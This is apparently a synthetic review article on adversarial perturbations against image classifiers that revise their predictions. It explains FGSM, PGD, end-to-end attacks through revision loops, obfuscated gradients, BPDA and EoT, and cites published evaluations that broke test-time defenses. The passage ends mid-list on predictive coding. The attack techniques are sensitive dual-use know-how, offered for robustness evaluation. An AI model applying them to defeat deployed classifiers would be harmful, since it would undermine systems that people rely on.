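# Robustness of Self-Correcting Classifiers to Adversarial Perturbations

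## Adversarial perturbations and classifiers that revise their answers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a classifier's input, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. In the usual case, someone alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labeled the photograph correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Most defenses train a more robust network that still goes from input to label in one pass. A smaller group adds revision, in which the system computes all or part of a first answer, then does further computation on the same input and may change the label. Whether revision can undo an adversarial perturbation depends heavily on whether the attacker took the revision into account.

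### Perturbations, budgets and the two basic attacks

Let x be the input (a list of numbers between 0 and 1), y its correct label and δ the perturbation. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) set out a threat model in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. An attack succeeds if δ stays within a perturbation budget ε, x + δ remains a valid image, and the classifier gives x + δ any label other than y. They also assume a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights and its defense. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers.

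A budget must specify a norm, the rule that measures the size of δ. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, list three common norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which allows each color value to change by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

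The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Training a network means computing how its loss L, a number that is large when the answer is wrong, changes with the weights θ. FGSM computes how the loss changes with the input instead, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

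x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

A linear classifier shows why such small steps do so much damage. Suppose it multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and picks a class by the sign of the total. An attacker who moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight shifts the total by ε × (average weight size) × (number of inputs). With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. Each input contributes only about 0.0003 on average, but all the contributions have the same sign. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, they typically shift the total by about 0.017.

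For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though the digits remained legible. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around each input. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the path from an image to its adversarial version into segments on which the network is exactly linear. It finds many such segments, and more along FGSM directions than along random ones. FGSM still fools deep networks, but the gradient at the original image is a rough guide to how the network behaves elsewhere within the budget.

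Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the gradient again after every small step. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Π is the projection, which brings any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly and showed no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

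The measured accuracy of a defense depends on the attack used to test it. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, all at the same budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack within that budget. Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier defense, tested only with FGSM, with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform gray, so the 70% figure reflected the weakness of FGSM.

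### Adversarial training, the defense to beat

The network in that example came from adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial inputs generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a nested problem:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum for each training image, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. The resulting robustness depends on the strength of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on a mixture of clean and FGSM inputs, while training on random noise of the same size left the error above 86%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained only on FGSM inputs overfit to them and had no resistance to PGD.

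Adversarial training remains the standard of comparison. It produces a static classifier, which answers after a single forward pass with fixed weights and an unaltered input. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the best model scores 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under attack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

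Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Across the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track, Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.6 percentage points relative to ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. A defense that revises its answers could therefore be useful either by adding robustness on top of adversarial training or by providing comparable robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

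### Where revision can act

A self-correcting classifier is one that can revise its first prediction by further computation on the same input. Croce and colleagues distinguish defenses that alter the input before the model classifies it from those that alter the model while it runs. Purification alters an input to remove an adversarial perturbation, and can use an auxiliary network or the classifier's own gradients. Defenses that alter the model can change its activations (the intermediate values passed between layers), stored statistics or weights.

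Revision can also act on the output. A language model can read its own answer and answer again, without changing its weights or repairing the original question. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this setting, and much of the bookkeeping below comes from work on language models.

Classifiers that revise their answers are appealing because they can adapt their computation to each input, which static classifiers cannot do. This has worked for natural disturbances such as blur and noise. However, it usually slows classification. With the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues examined, classifying an image took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the underlying static model.

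### First-pass and end-to-end attacks

Attacks on a self-correcting classifier differ in which prediction they target. A first-pass attack targets the network's first prediction and does not account for revision, while an end-to-end attack targets the final prediction and accounts for every revision step.

The linear classifier from above can show the difference. In this example, its 3,072 inputs form 1,536 pairs of neighbors, and the two weights in each pair are +0.015 and −0.005, so the average weight size is still 0.01. The revision step replaces both values in each pair with their average and classifies the image again. We assume that neighboring values in the clean image are equal, so averaging doesn't change it, and that its score is 0.4, where a positive score is correct.

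A first-pass attacker lowers the first value in every pair by 8/255 and raises the second by the same amount. The score falls from 0.4 to −0.56, so the first prediction is wrong. The defense then appears to work perfectly, because averaging each pair cancels the perturbation, which returns the score to 0.4 and corrects the prediction.

An end-to-end attacker knows about the averaging and lowers both values in every pair by the same amount. The two weights partly offset each other, so the first score falls by only 0.48, to −0.08, which is half the drop the attacker could have caused. But averaging does not remove equal changes, so the final prediction is wrong.

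Revision still provides some protection here. The first-pass attack flips the static classifier's label for an image with a clean score of 0.7, but no perturbation within the budget can flip the revised label. If clean scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.96, robust accuracy would be zero for the static classifier and 50% for the self-correcting one. A first-pass attack would put the self-correcting classifier at 100%, twice the true figure, because it targets the initial prediction instead of the revised one.

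Computing an end-to-end attack is easy in this case because averaging is linear. Real revision loops can have obfuscated gradients, which are missing, noisy or misleading, so evaluators have often instead used inputs computed against the underlying static network. The results still depend on the details of the attack. Croce and colleagues tested a defense by Kang and colleagues in which an extra layer moves the network's internal features toward a stable point before the final classification. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained static network had a robust accuracy of 53.9%. When they ran AutoAttack on that network and passed the resulting images to the full defense, it classified 60.9% correctly, an apparent gain of seven points.

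The gain arose because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool its target and stops perturbing an image once the target misclassifies it. The static network was robust, so most of the transferred images were unperturbed. Croce and colleagues switched to a variant of PGD that keeps raising the loss on every image for 100 steps, still against the static network. The defense's accuracy was then 52.2%, slightly below that of the network it was supposed to improve. Neither attack targeted the extra layer, so 52.2% is only an upper bound on the defense's robust accuracy.

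### The arithmetic of revision

Two rates describe how revision changes a classifier's predictions on a set of inputs. The recovery rate r is the share of initially wrong predictions that revision corrects. The harm rate h is the share of initially right predictions that revision makes wrong.

Let A be the first-pass accuracy on a set of N inputs. The first pass gets AN of them right, and revision keeps a share 1 − h of those. It gets (1 − A)N wrong, and revision repairs a share r. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

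final accuracy = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)r

This equation is true by definition, so it holds for any classifier and any fixed set of inputs. Yang and colleagues derive the same equation for language models, calling 1 − h the "confidence level" and r the "critique score". In the table below, the first two rows are invented examples, and the last two use their measurements on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

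| Set of inputs | A | h | r | Kept, A(1 − h) | Repaired, (1 − A)r | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images (illustration) | 10% | 5% | 40% | 9.5% | 36.0% | 45.5% |
| Clean images (illustration) | 95% | 2% | 30% | 93.1% | 1.5% | 94.6% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 65.1% | 13.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 90.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |

On the attacked set, revision raises accuracy from 10% to 45.5%. On the clean set, it lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, even though the recovery rate is fifteen times the harm rate. Revision helps only when (1 − A)r exceeds Ah, where A is first-pass accuracy, r is the recovery rate and h is the harm rate. When A is 95%, few errors remain to correct, so with r at 30%, any harm rate above about 1.6% lowers clean accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect,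 which also appears in the language model results. GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones than the weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct did, but its accuracy fell by 1.5 points while Llama3-8B-Instruct's rose by 7.1.

Recovery and harm rates also tend to rise and fall together. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors in its answers, its average recovery rate over three tasks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, and its harm rate from 9.1% to 32.2%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered both. Much of what looks like skill at correction can be a general tendency to change answers, which raises accuracy on an attacked set but lowers it on a clean one.

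Published recovery and regression rates use different denominators. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses "correction" and "corruption" for the same two conditional rates, whereas *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts recoveries and regressions as shares of all questions, so the change in accuracy is recovery minus regression. By the second definition, the illustrative attacked set has a recovery of 36 points and a regression of 0.5 points. A "recovery rate of 36%" and a "recovery rate of 40%" could therefore describe the same experiment.

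*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model revises its answers repeatedly and r and h stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges to r/(r + h) wherever it started. For the illustrative attacked set, the limit is 89%, which would recover nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack. The paper's curves fit language models that sample a fresh answer each round and see only the previous one. There is little reason to expect constant rates from an image classifier under attack. The first round repairs the inputs that are easiest to repair, and a deterministic loop that has settled on a wrong label does not sample a new answer, so r should fall in later rounds.

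The larger problem with any such projection is that r and h depend on both the classifier and its inputs, which an end-to-end attacker chooses. In the example with averaged pairs, the recovery rate is 100% under the first-pass attack and 0% under the end-to-end attack, for the same classifier and budget. The attacker looks for perturbations that cause errors the revision will not correct, which makes r small. Where the first prediction is hard to flip, the attacker can leave it right and target the revision instead, which makes h large. If the attacked set in the table had r = 2% and h = 60%, final accuracy would be 5.8%, lower than the first-pass accuracy of 10%.

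A recovery rate measured under an attack that targets only the first pass shows that the revision step can remove one kind of perturbation, but it is weak evidence of robustness. The relevant measure of security is the final accuracy under the strongest end-to-end attack run so far, compared with the static classifier's robust accuracy at the same budget.

### Revision without an attacker

Revision can work well on inputs that nobody has tampered with. *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis, 2026) builds revision into the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer layer uses self-attention to set how much each word's representation draws on every other word's, and normally does this once. In Fixed-Point Self-Attention, the layer repeatedly feeds the result back and recomputes those proportions until the result almost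 stops changing, while the content being mixed stays fixed. One version stops at a preset tolerance, and another uses a small trained network to determine when to stop, a method called learned halting.

Mathur and colleagues count how often the extra iterations change a prediction for better or worse. On language tasks, at about 1.3 times the computation of the standard model BERT-Base, learned halting produced 7.4% helpful revisions and 1.2% harmful ones, compared with 5.9% and 1.5% for the preset tolerance at the same computation. Learned halting was better on both counts, so its advantage here cannot come merely from changing more answers.

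The paper defines the helpful rate as the fraction of examples in which the final iteration corrects an initially wrong prediction, which appears to mean a fraction of all examples, not only of those initially wrong. It does not define the harmful rate. If the harmful rate has the same denominator, learned halting adds a net 6.2 points of accuracy.

The paper's other results support that reading. Mathur and colleagues report that a single iteration performs like the BERT-Base baseline, which averages 78.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and that the full method with learned halting reaches 88.4. If the two percentages were conditional rates, an accuracy near 78% would rise by less than one point, far short of the reported gain of 10.1. As shares of all examples, they correspond to a recovery rate of about 34% and a harm rate of about 1.5%. These rates are approximate because the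 GLUE average mixes accuracy with other measures.

For images, Mathur and colleagues report tests on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 common corruptions to photographs. At 1.3 times the computation of a standard vision transformer, their model had a mean corruption error of 66.9, against 68.7 for an ordinary network made deeper to use the same computation (lower is better). The extra iterations therefore help somewhat with degraded images. But the corruptions are the same for every model and don't depend on the gradients of the network under test. They report no adversarial attacks, such as FGSM or PGD, on the first or last prediction, and their revision rates don't show how the loop would fare against an attacker who computes gradients through it.

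## How attacks are computed through a revision loop

To attack a self-correcting classifier's final prediction, an attacker treats the network and all its rounds of revision as one function and searches for a perturbation that makes the output wrong. The attacker can still search with PGD, but the gradient has to pass backward through every round, which can make it useless even when revision has not made the classifier any harder to fool.

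### The gradient of a loop

Let z₀ = x + δ be the perturbed input and R one round of revision, so that zₜ₊₁ = R(zₜ). After T rounds, the classifier labels z_T. If the loop revises internal values as well as the input, z holds both. One step of end-to-end PGD goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs all T rounds and keeps the intermediate results.
2. At the final prediction, the attacker computes the loss and its gradient with respect to z_T.
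3. Working backward, the attacker multiplies this gradient by the derivatives of each round in turn.
4. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, and the attacker uses its sign for an ordinary PGD step.

In symbols, with Jₜ for the matrix of partial derivatives of round t and ᵀ for the transpose,

gradient at the input = J₀ᵀ J₁ᵀ ⋯ J_{T−1}ᵀ ∇L(z_T)

A first-pass attack leaves out the product of the rounds' derivatives and takes the gradient at z₀. Standard software computes this product automatically if every operation in the loop has a useful derivative. Some loops revise z by taking a gradient step, z − γ∇A(z), to lower an auxiliary loss A. The derivative of such a round contains the second derivatives of A, which the software can also calculate with extra computation.

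The backward pass uses the activations from every round, so memory use grows in proportion to T. An attacker who runs out of memory can save only the state at the start of each round and recompute the rest, which adds roughly one forward run. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a shorter loop and try it on the full one, as Croce and colleagues did when they used 5 rounds to attack a 20-round defense.

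Attacking a revision loop is also slow, since every attack step requires a full run of the loop. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD needed a median of only three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network, but that some images need thousands. The usual advice is to allow at least 1,000. They save much of this computation by stopping when PGD returns to a perturbation it has already tried. With a fixed step size, PGD would then repeat the same path forever, so stopping cannot change the result. The same method should work for a deterministic revision loop, but not for a randomized one, because the gradient at a given point differs from run to run.

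### Useless gradients without robustness

A loop that revises a single number shows how the gradient can fail. Suppose a classifier answers "high" for inputs above 0.5 and "low" for inputs below it, and each round of revision replaces z with 3z² − 2z³. Revision moves values below 0.5 toward 0 and values above 0.5 toward 1, so it never changes an answer, and the loop is exactly as robust as the static classifier. An attacker who can change the input by up to 0.1 can flip the label of 0.45 by raising it to 0.55.

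The derivative of one round is 6z(1 − z). For a starting value of 0.45, the product of these derivatives is 4.8 after five rounds, about 10⁻⁸ after ten and less than 10⁻⁷⁹ after thirteen. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still use a gradient scaled by 10⁻⁸. But the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning rounds the thirteen-round product to zero, and an attack that starts from the original input then never changes it. As a result, the classifier appears to withstand FGSM and PGD. At exactly 0.5, each round instead multiplies the gradient by 1.5, or by about 11 million over forty rounds.

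Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the term obfuscated gradients for defenses whose construction denies the attacker a useful gradient. They distinguish three kinds:

- Vanishing or exploding gradients, as in the example above, often come from defenses that feed the output of one computation into the next. Unrolled, such a loop is an extremely deep network.
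- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some step has no useful derivative. Rounding, projection and picking the best of several candidates all have this effect.
- Stochastic gradients come from random choices made while the classifier runs. A single run gives the gradient for one set of choices, and the next prediction uses another.

Signed steps, which many revision loops use and which come from PGD, are a less obvious case of gradient shattering. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Automatic differentiation therefore treats a round of the form z − γ·sign(∇A(z)) as if it copied its input. The software returns a gradient without raising an error, but that gradient ignores how a change in the input alters the revision.

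### Working around a bad gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defense forward but substitutes a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. If g is a purification step that changes the image only slightly, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇L(f) evaluated at g(x)

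The attacker purifies the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the original. In the one-number example, the identity replaces a derivative of zero with one, so PGD climbs past 0.5 as it would against the static classifier. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Athalye and colleagues also found that using the substitute in the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack many times less effective against one defense and made it fail completely against another.

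The identity is a poorer substitute for a long loop, whose output may be far from its input. Croce and colleagues therefore sometimes average the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images z₁, …, z_T:

update direction = sign( (1/T) · Σₜ ∇L(f(zₜ), y) )

This pushes the whole path of revision toward a wrong label, not only its last point. Athalye and colleagues propose another method for loops that move an input onto a set of acceptable images. The attacker searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, and so can compute the attack without the loop.

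The standard tool against randomness is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many runs of the defense. It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Suppose the noise in one entry of the gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation ten times the entry's true value. One run then gives the correct sign about 54% of the time, while the average of 200 runs gives it about 92% of the time. Croce and colleagues used 200 runs per step against one purification defense. An evaluator can also fix the random seed to remove the noise and measure how much of the apparent robustness came from it.

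Two further methods avoid differentiating the loop. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on the static network, whose gradients are usually reliable, and then applies it to the full defense. Gradient-free attacks query the full defense and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs. Square Attack uses the classifier's score for each class, while RayS uses only the predicted label. Both methods are valid tests because any perturbation within the budget that causes a wrong final label counts as a successful attack, however the attacker found it.

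Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks using these workarounds broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

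### Why surviving FGSM says little

FGSM tries a single perturbation, normally at one of the 2³⁰⁷² corners of the box that the ℓ∞ budget forms around a CIFAR-10 image. That corner is the best perturbation only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the first gradient. A classifier can become accurate there while remaining wrong at many other corners.

In *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021), one comparison model was a large static network trained on FGSM inputs. It classified 72.20% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, 91.63% under FGSM and 0.01% under PGD. Accuracy was higher under FGSM than on clean images because the network had learned to predict the label from the perturbation itself, an effect known as label leaking.

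A revision loop can also make a classifier look more robust than it is, even without training that has this effect. If revision makes the loss surface curve around the input, the gradient there may be zero or point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. PGD can often recover from a bad first step because it recomputes the gradient at each new point. It should therefore do at least as well as single-step FGSM, and when FGSM does better, PGD has probably become stuck.

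Athalye and colleagues list this reversal as one of five signs of bad gradients. The others are that black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, that an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs, that random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none, and that a larger budget does not raise the success rate. The one-number loop shows why a single check is not enough. FGSM and PGD tie on this loop because neither moves the input, so comparing them does not reveal the bad gradients. But random sampling within the budget flips the label a quarter of the time, and increasing the budget does not help the gradient attacks.

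A defense can pass all five checks and still obfuscate its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines defenses that inject random noise into the network and warns against treating the five signs as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the signs do not cover every case of obfuscation.

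### Online purification, from 51.02% to 3.7%

Shi and colleagues' own defense shows how inaccurate an evaluation can be. They train a classifier together with an auxiliary task that needs no labels. In the version that did best on CIFAR-10, the task is consistency, which means the network should give similar outputs for an image and a flipped and cropped copy of it. They reasoned that a perturbation that causes a misclassification will usually reduce consistency too, so restoring consistency should help restore the correct label.

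Purification runs PGD in reverse, taking five signed steps of 4/255 that lower the auxiliary loss while keeping the total change within a purification budget. Because the attacker's budget is unknown, the defense repeats this for a range of purification budgets and keeps the image with the lowest auxiliary loss. Croce and colleagues count eleven budgets, five steps and two copies of the image, or 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification.

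Shi and colleagues tested a small network with first-pass attacks at 8/255:

| Input | Before purification | After purification |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.36% | 84.07% |
| FGSM | 22.81% | 51.02% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.15% | 51.42% |

PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the first prediction, but purification removed the difference. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was higher under PGD (27.55%) than under FGSM (22.93%). Croce and colleagues flagged this pattern as a reason for suspicion. It suggests that PGD's extra strength went into fooling a prediction that the defense was going to discard. It does not prove that the loop has bad gradients, because neither attack used the loop's gradients.

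Shi and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the purification. This attacker raises the classification loss while holding down the auxiliary loss, to find an image that is misclassified but appears to need no repair. This approach did not strengthen the attack, and with the consistency task, accuracy after purification rose as the attacker put more weight on the auxiliary loss. They concluded that knowing about the defense gives an attacker no straightforward advantage. But their attack measured both losses on the unpurified image, so its objective did not include the revised label.

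Croce and colleagues attacked that label directly with 1,000 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and averaged the gradients over the images produced during purification. Accuracy fell to 3.7% on the first 1,000 test images. A rerun of the FGSM transfer attack on the same pretrained network gave 54.5% accuracy, close to the published 51.02%, so a faulty copy of the defense cannot explain the drop.

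The drop reflects the combined effect of taking many steps instead of one, targeting the end of the loop instead of the start, and averaging gradients. Croce and colleagues do not report how much the averaging alone contributed. Averaging probably helps because a tiny change in the input can flip the sign of a purification step or change which of the eleven budgets is selected, so the gradient at one final image is a poor guide to the gradient at the next. The underlying network scored 0.0% without purification, so the defense added at most 3.7 points of robust accuracy, and classifying an image took 518 times as long.

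### Nine defenses, one pattern

That attack was part of a larger study in which Croce and colleagues tested nine recent defenses that run an iterative procedure at test time. Seven of them purify the input, and two adapt the model's internal values. The researchers used the original code and trained weights where these were available, built an attack for each defense, and compared the result with the robust accuracy of the same network without the defense. For the main comparison they used CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where they tested the strongest claim made for that defense, at 2/255.

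The published figures for all nine defenses were too high, and for four of them robust accuracy fell to less than half the published figure. Five of the nine were added to a network that was already adversarially robust. Four of these lowered the network's robust accuracy by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth left it unchanged at 66.6%. The other four defenses were added to networks with little or no robustness and raised their accuracy by 3.7 to 33.7 points. The largest gain came from a generative purifier, but the defended classifier was still much less robust than one trained with ordinary adversarial training.

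The evidence that revision does harm is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help. Most of these tests use 1,000 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Losses of one or two points could be partly noise, although using the same images for both measurements reduces that noise. But the defended accuracies are upper bounds, and a better attack could only lower them.

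No single attack worked best in every case. The figures in the main comparison came from transfer attacks, BPDA with or without EoT, plain gradients through the whole defense and, in one case, RayS. In that case, perturbations transferred from the static network were stronger than RayS, leaving 63.7% accuracy compared with 66.6%. The RobustBench leaderboard can use AutoAttack for every entry partly because, as Croce and colleagues note, the leaderboard excludes randomized models and models that optimize during inference.

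The evaluations of two input-repair defenses also counted unperturbed images as attacks, as in the stable-network example, and AutoAttack looked weaker than simpler attacks. In a replication of one of them, accuracy was 67.0% on AutoAttack images transferred from the static network and 63.9% on APGD images that stayed perturbed.

This test nearly always makes the defense look more robust than it is. Let S be the static network's robust accuracy. A share S of the transferred images are then clean images that the first pass gets right, so the measured accuracy is S(1 − h) + (1 − S)r, where h is the harm rate on clean images and r is the recovery rate on the rest. Usually h is small, and r tends to be high because AutoAttack stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary. With h small, even a modest r produces an apparent gain, regardless of how revision would affect the perturbed images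 missing from the test.

### Recommendations for testing revision

Croce and colleagues extended an existing checklist for static defenses with six recommendations:

- Transfer attacks from the underlying static network and from other robust models. Pass on the perturbed image even when the attack failed on its original target.
- Use black-box attacks, such as Square Attack and RayS, to check that the full defense is more robust than the static network.
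- Run strong white-box attacks on the full defense wherever possible, with several loss functions and restarts.
- If gradients fail, try BPDA with different substitutes, including averages over intermediate images.
- If the defense is random, use EoT or fix the seed at each attack step.
- Always try to build an attack for the specific defense, and expect it to beat the generic ones.

An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a generic one, because an attacker who knows the defense can still use the generic attack. An adaptive attack that does worse is a poor attack, so the comparison is a useful check on the evaluation. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), a study of defect detection in product images, reports both outcomes. It combines EoT, BPDA and PGD to attack the whole pipeline. On one dataset, this adaptive attack cut a detection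 score from 97.7 to 67.1, compared with 76.2 for ordinary PGD and 78.2 for FGSM, as expected. On another, a score for locating the defects was 79.1 under the adaptive attack but 72.1 under ordinary PGD, so 72.1 is the better estimate of robustness there.

Other recent work applies parts of this advice. *ATAC* (2025) defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by correcting an image's internal representation when a score passes a threshold. The paper also presents an attack that deliberately triggers the correction and then uses EoT to raise the loss over the whole pipeline. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests an EoT attack on its randomized defense, then limits its robustness claim to black-box transfer attacks and describes the fully adaptive attacker as an open challenge. This claim is weaker than one of white-box robustness, but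 it makes clear which attacks the figures cover.

Evaluators of randomized defenses must also decide how many random draws to use. Diffusion-based purification, for example, uses an image generator to clean the input. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) attributes inflated results for this defense to faulty gradients and too few random draws, and recommends at least 50 draws for defenses of this type.

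Croce and colleagues say that their results do not refute the general idea of test-time defenses. They still consider it promising, partly because extra computation by the defender might force the attacker to do even more. For example, 1,000 attack steps through the consistency defense take more than 100,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with about 1,000 for a static network. The defense failed despite this. The attacker also needs the extra computation only for the images under attack, while the defender has to run the revision on every image, including the harmless ones.

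In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) use the training data to find which directions in a network's last-layer features are most robust, and remove the others from its final weights. They report consistent gains under adaptive and transfer attacks with no increase in inference time. Because the change is the same for every input, the resulting classifier is static, which makes it a natural alternative to methods that use extra computation for revision.

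### The static record

If a self-correcting classifier beats its own underlying network, that shows only that revision adds something. To advance the field, it must also approach the best static classifier, which scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in Bunzel's July 2026 compilation. The best of the nine defenses in the 2022 study's main comparison scored 66.6%.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached the record by modifying a very large adversarially trained network that already scored 73.71%. Before each activation function, it inserts an operator that replaces any value close to its average over the training data with that average. This removes small deviations, leaving an attacker less to exploit. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 93.68% to 93.63%.

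The operator's derivative is zero in the range it flattens, so part of the gain could come from obfuscated gradients. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients, but report that the gain persists under black-box attacks. They also report that attacks designed for the operator lower robust accuracy slightly but leave it substantially above the original network's. Accuracy under the best attack may therefore be somewhat below 75.28%. RobustBench accepts adaptive evaluations alongside AutoAttack and aims to list the lowest accuracy established for each model, so a better attack could still lower the record. The unmodified network's 73.71% is a more conservative figure for comparison because it does not depend on the operator.

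## Top-down feedback and predictive coding

Most of the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues attacked repair the image and then classify it. Designers can also build revision into the network itself by adding connections from later layers back to earlier ones. Through this top-down feedback, the network uses a provisional interpretation of the whole image to change the features that produced it, then recomputes its answer. The idea comes from the brain, where connections between visual areas run in both directions.

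### Evidence from human and animal vision

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) cites two findings from vision research as motivation. Kar and colleagues (2019) reported evidence that recurrent circuits, in which signals travel around loops of neurons, are critical to object recognition in primates. People and monkeys seem to need these circuits most for images that are hard to recognize. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed that some adversarial images that fool computer vision also fool people who see them only briefly. Together, the findings suggest that the brain's first fast pass shares some weaknesses with artificial networks, and that further processing corrects some of its errors.

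That is a reason to try feedback in machines, but it is not evidence that feedback stops an attacker, because an image can be hard to recognize without being designed to defeat recurrent processing. The images that fooled hurried viewers amount to a transfer attack, since nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. People who look for longer may do better on them because the attacker never targeted the later processing, which is also why a self-correcting classifier often does well on first-pass attacks. Brief viewing also reduces the visual evidence available to the viewer, so missing feedback may not be the cause of mistakes made under time pressure.

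### How predictive coding works

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain uses top-down connections. Each layer in a hierarchy predicts the activity of the layer below. The higher layer then changes its own activity to reduce the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity. After several rounds, the layers should settle on an interpretation that accounts for the input.

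Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, turned the theory into a software package that adds predictive feedback to an existing image classifier. An ordinary forward pass sets the starting activity of every layer. Each later round then updates layer n as follows:

eₙ(t+1) = βₙ · F(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λₙ · dₙ(t) + (1 − βₙ − λₙ) · eₙ(t) − αₙ · ∇εₙ₋₁(t)

The four terms are:

- The forward term, weighted by β, is what the original network would compute from the current activity of the layer below.
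- The feedback term, weighted by λ, is the prediction dₙ that the layer above makes of this layer's activity.
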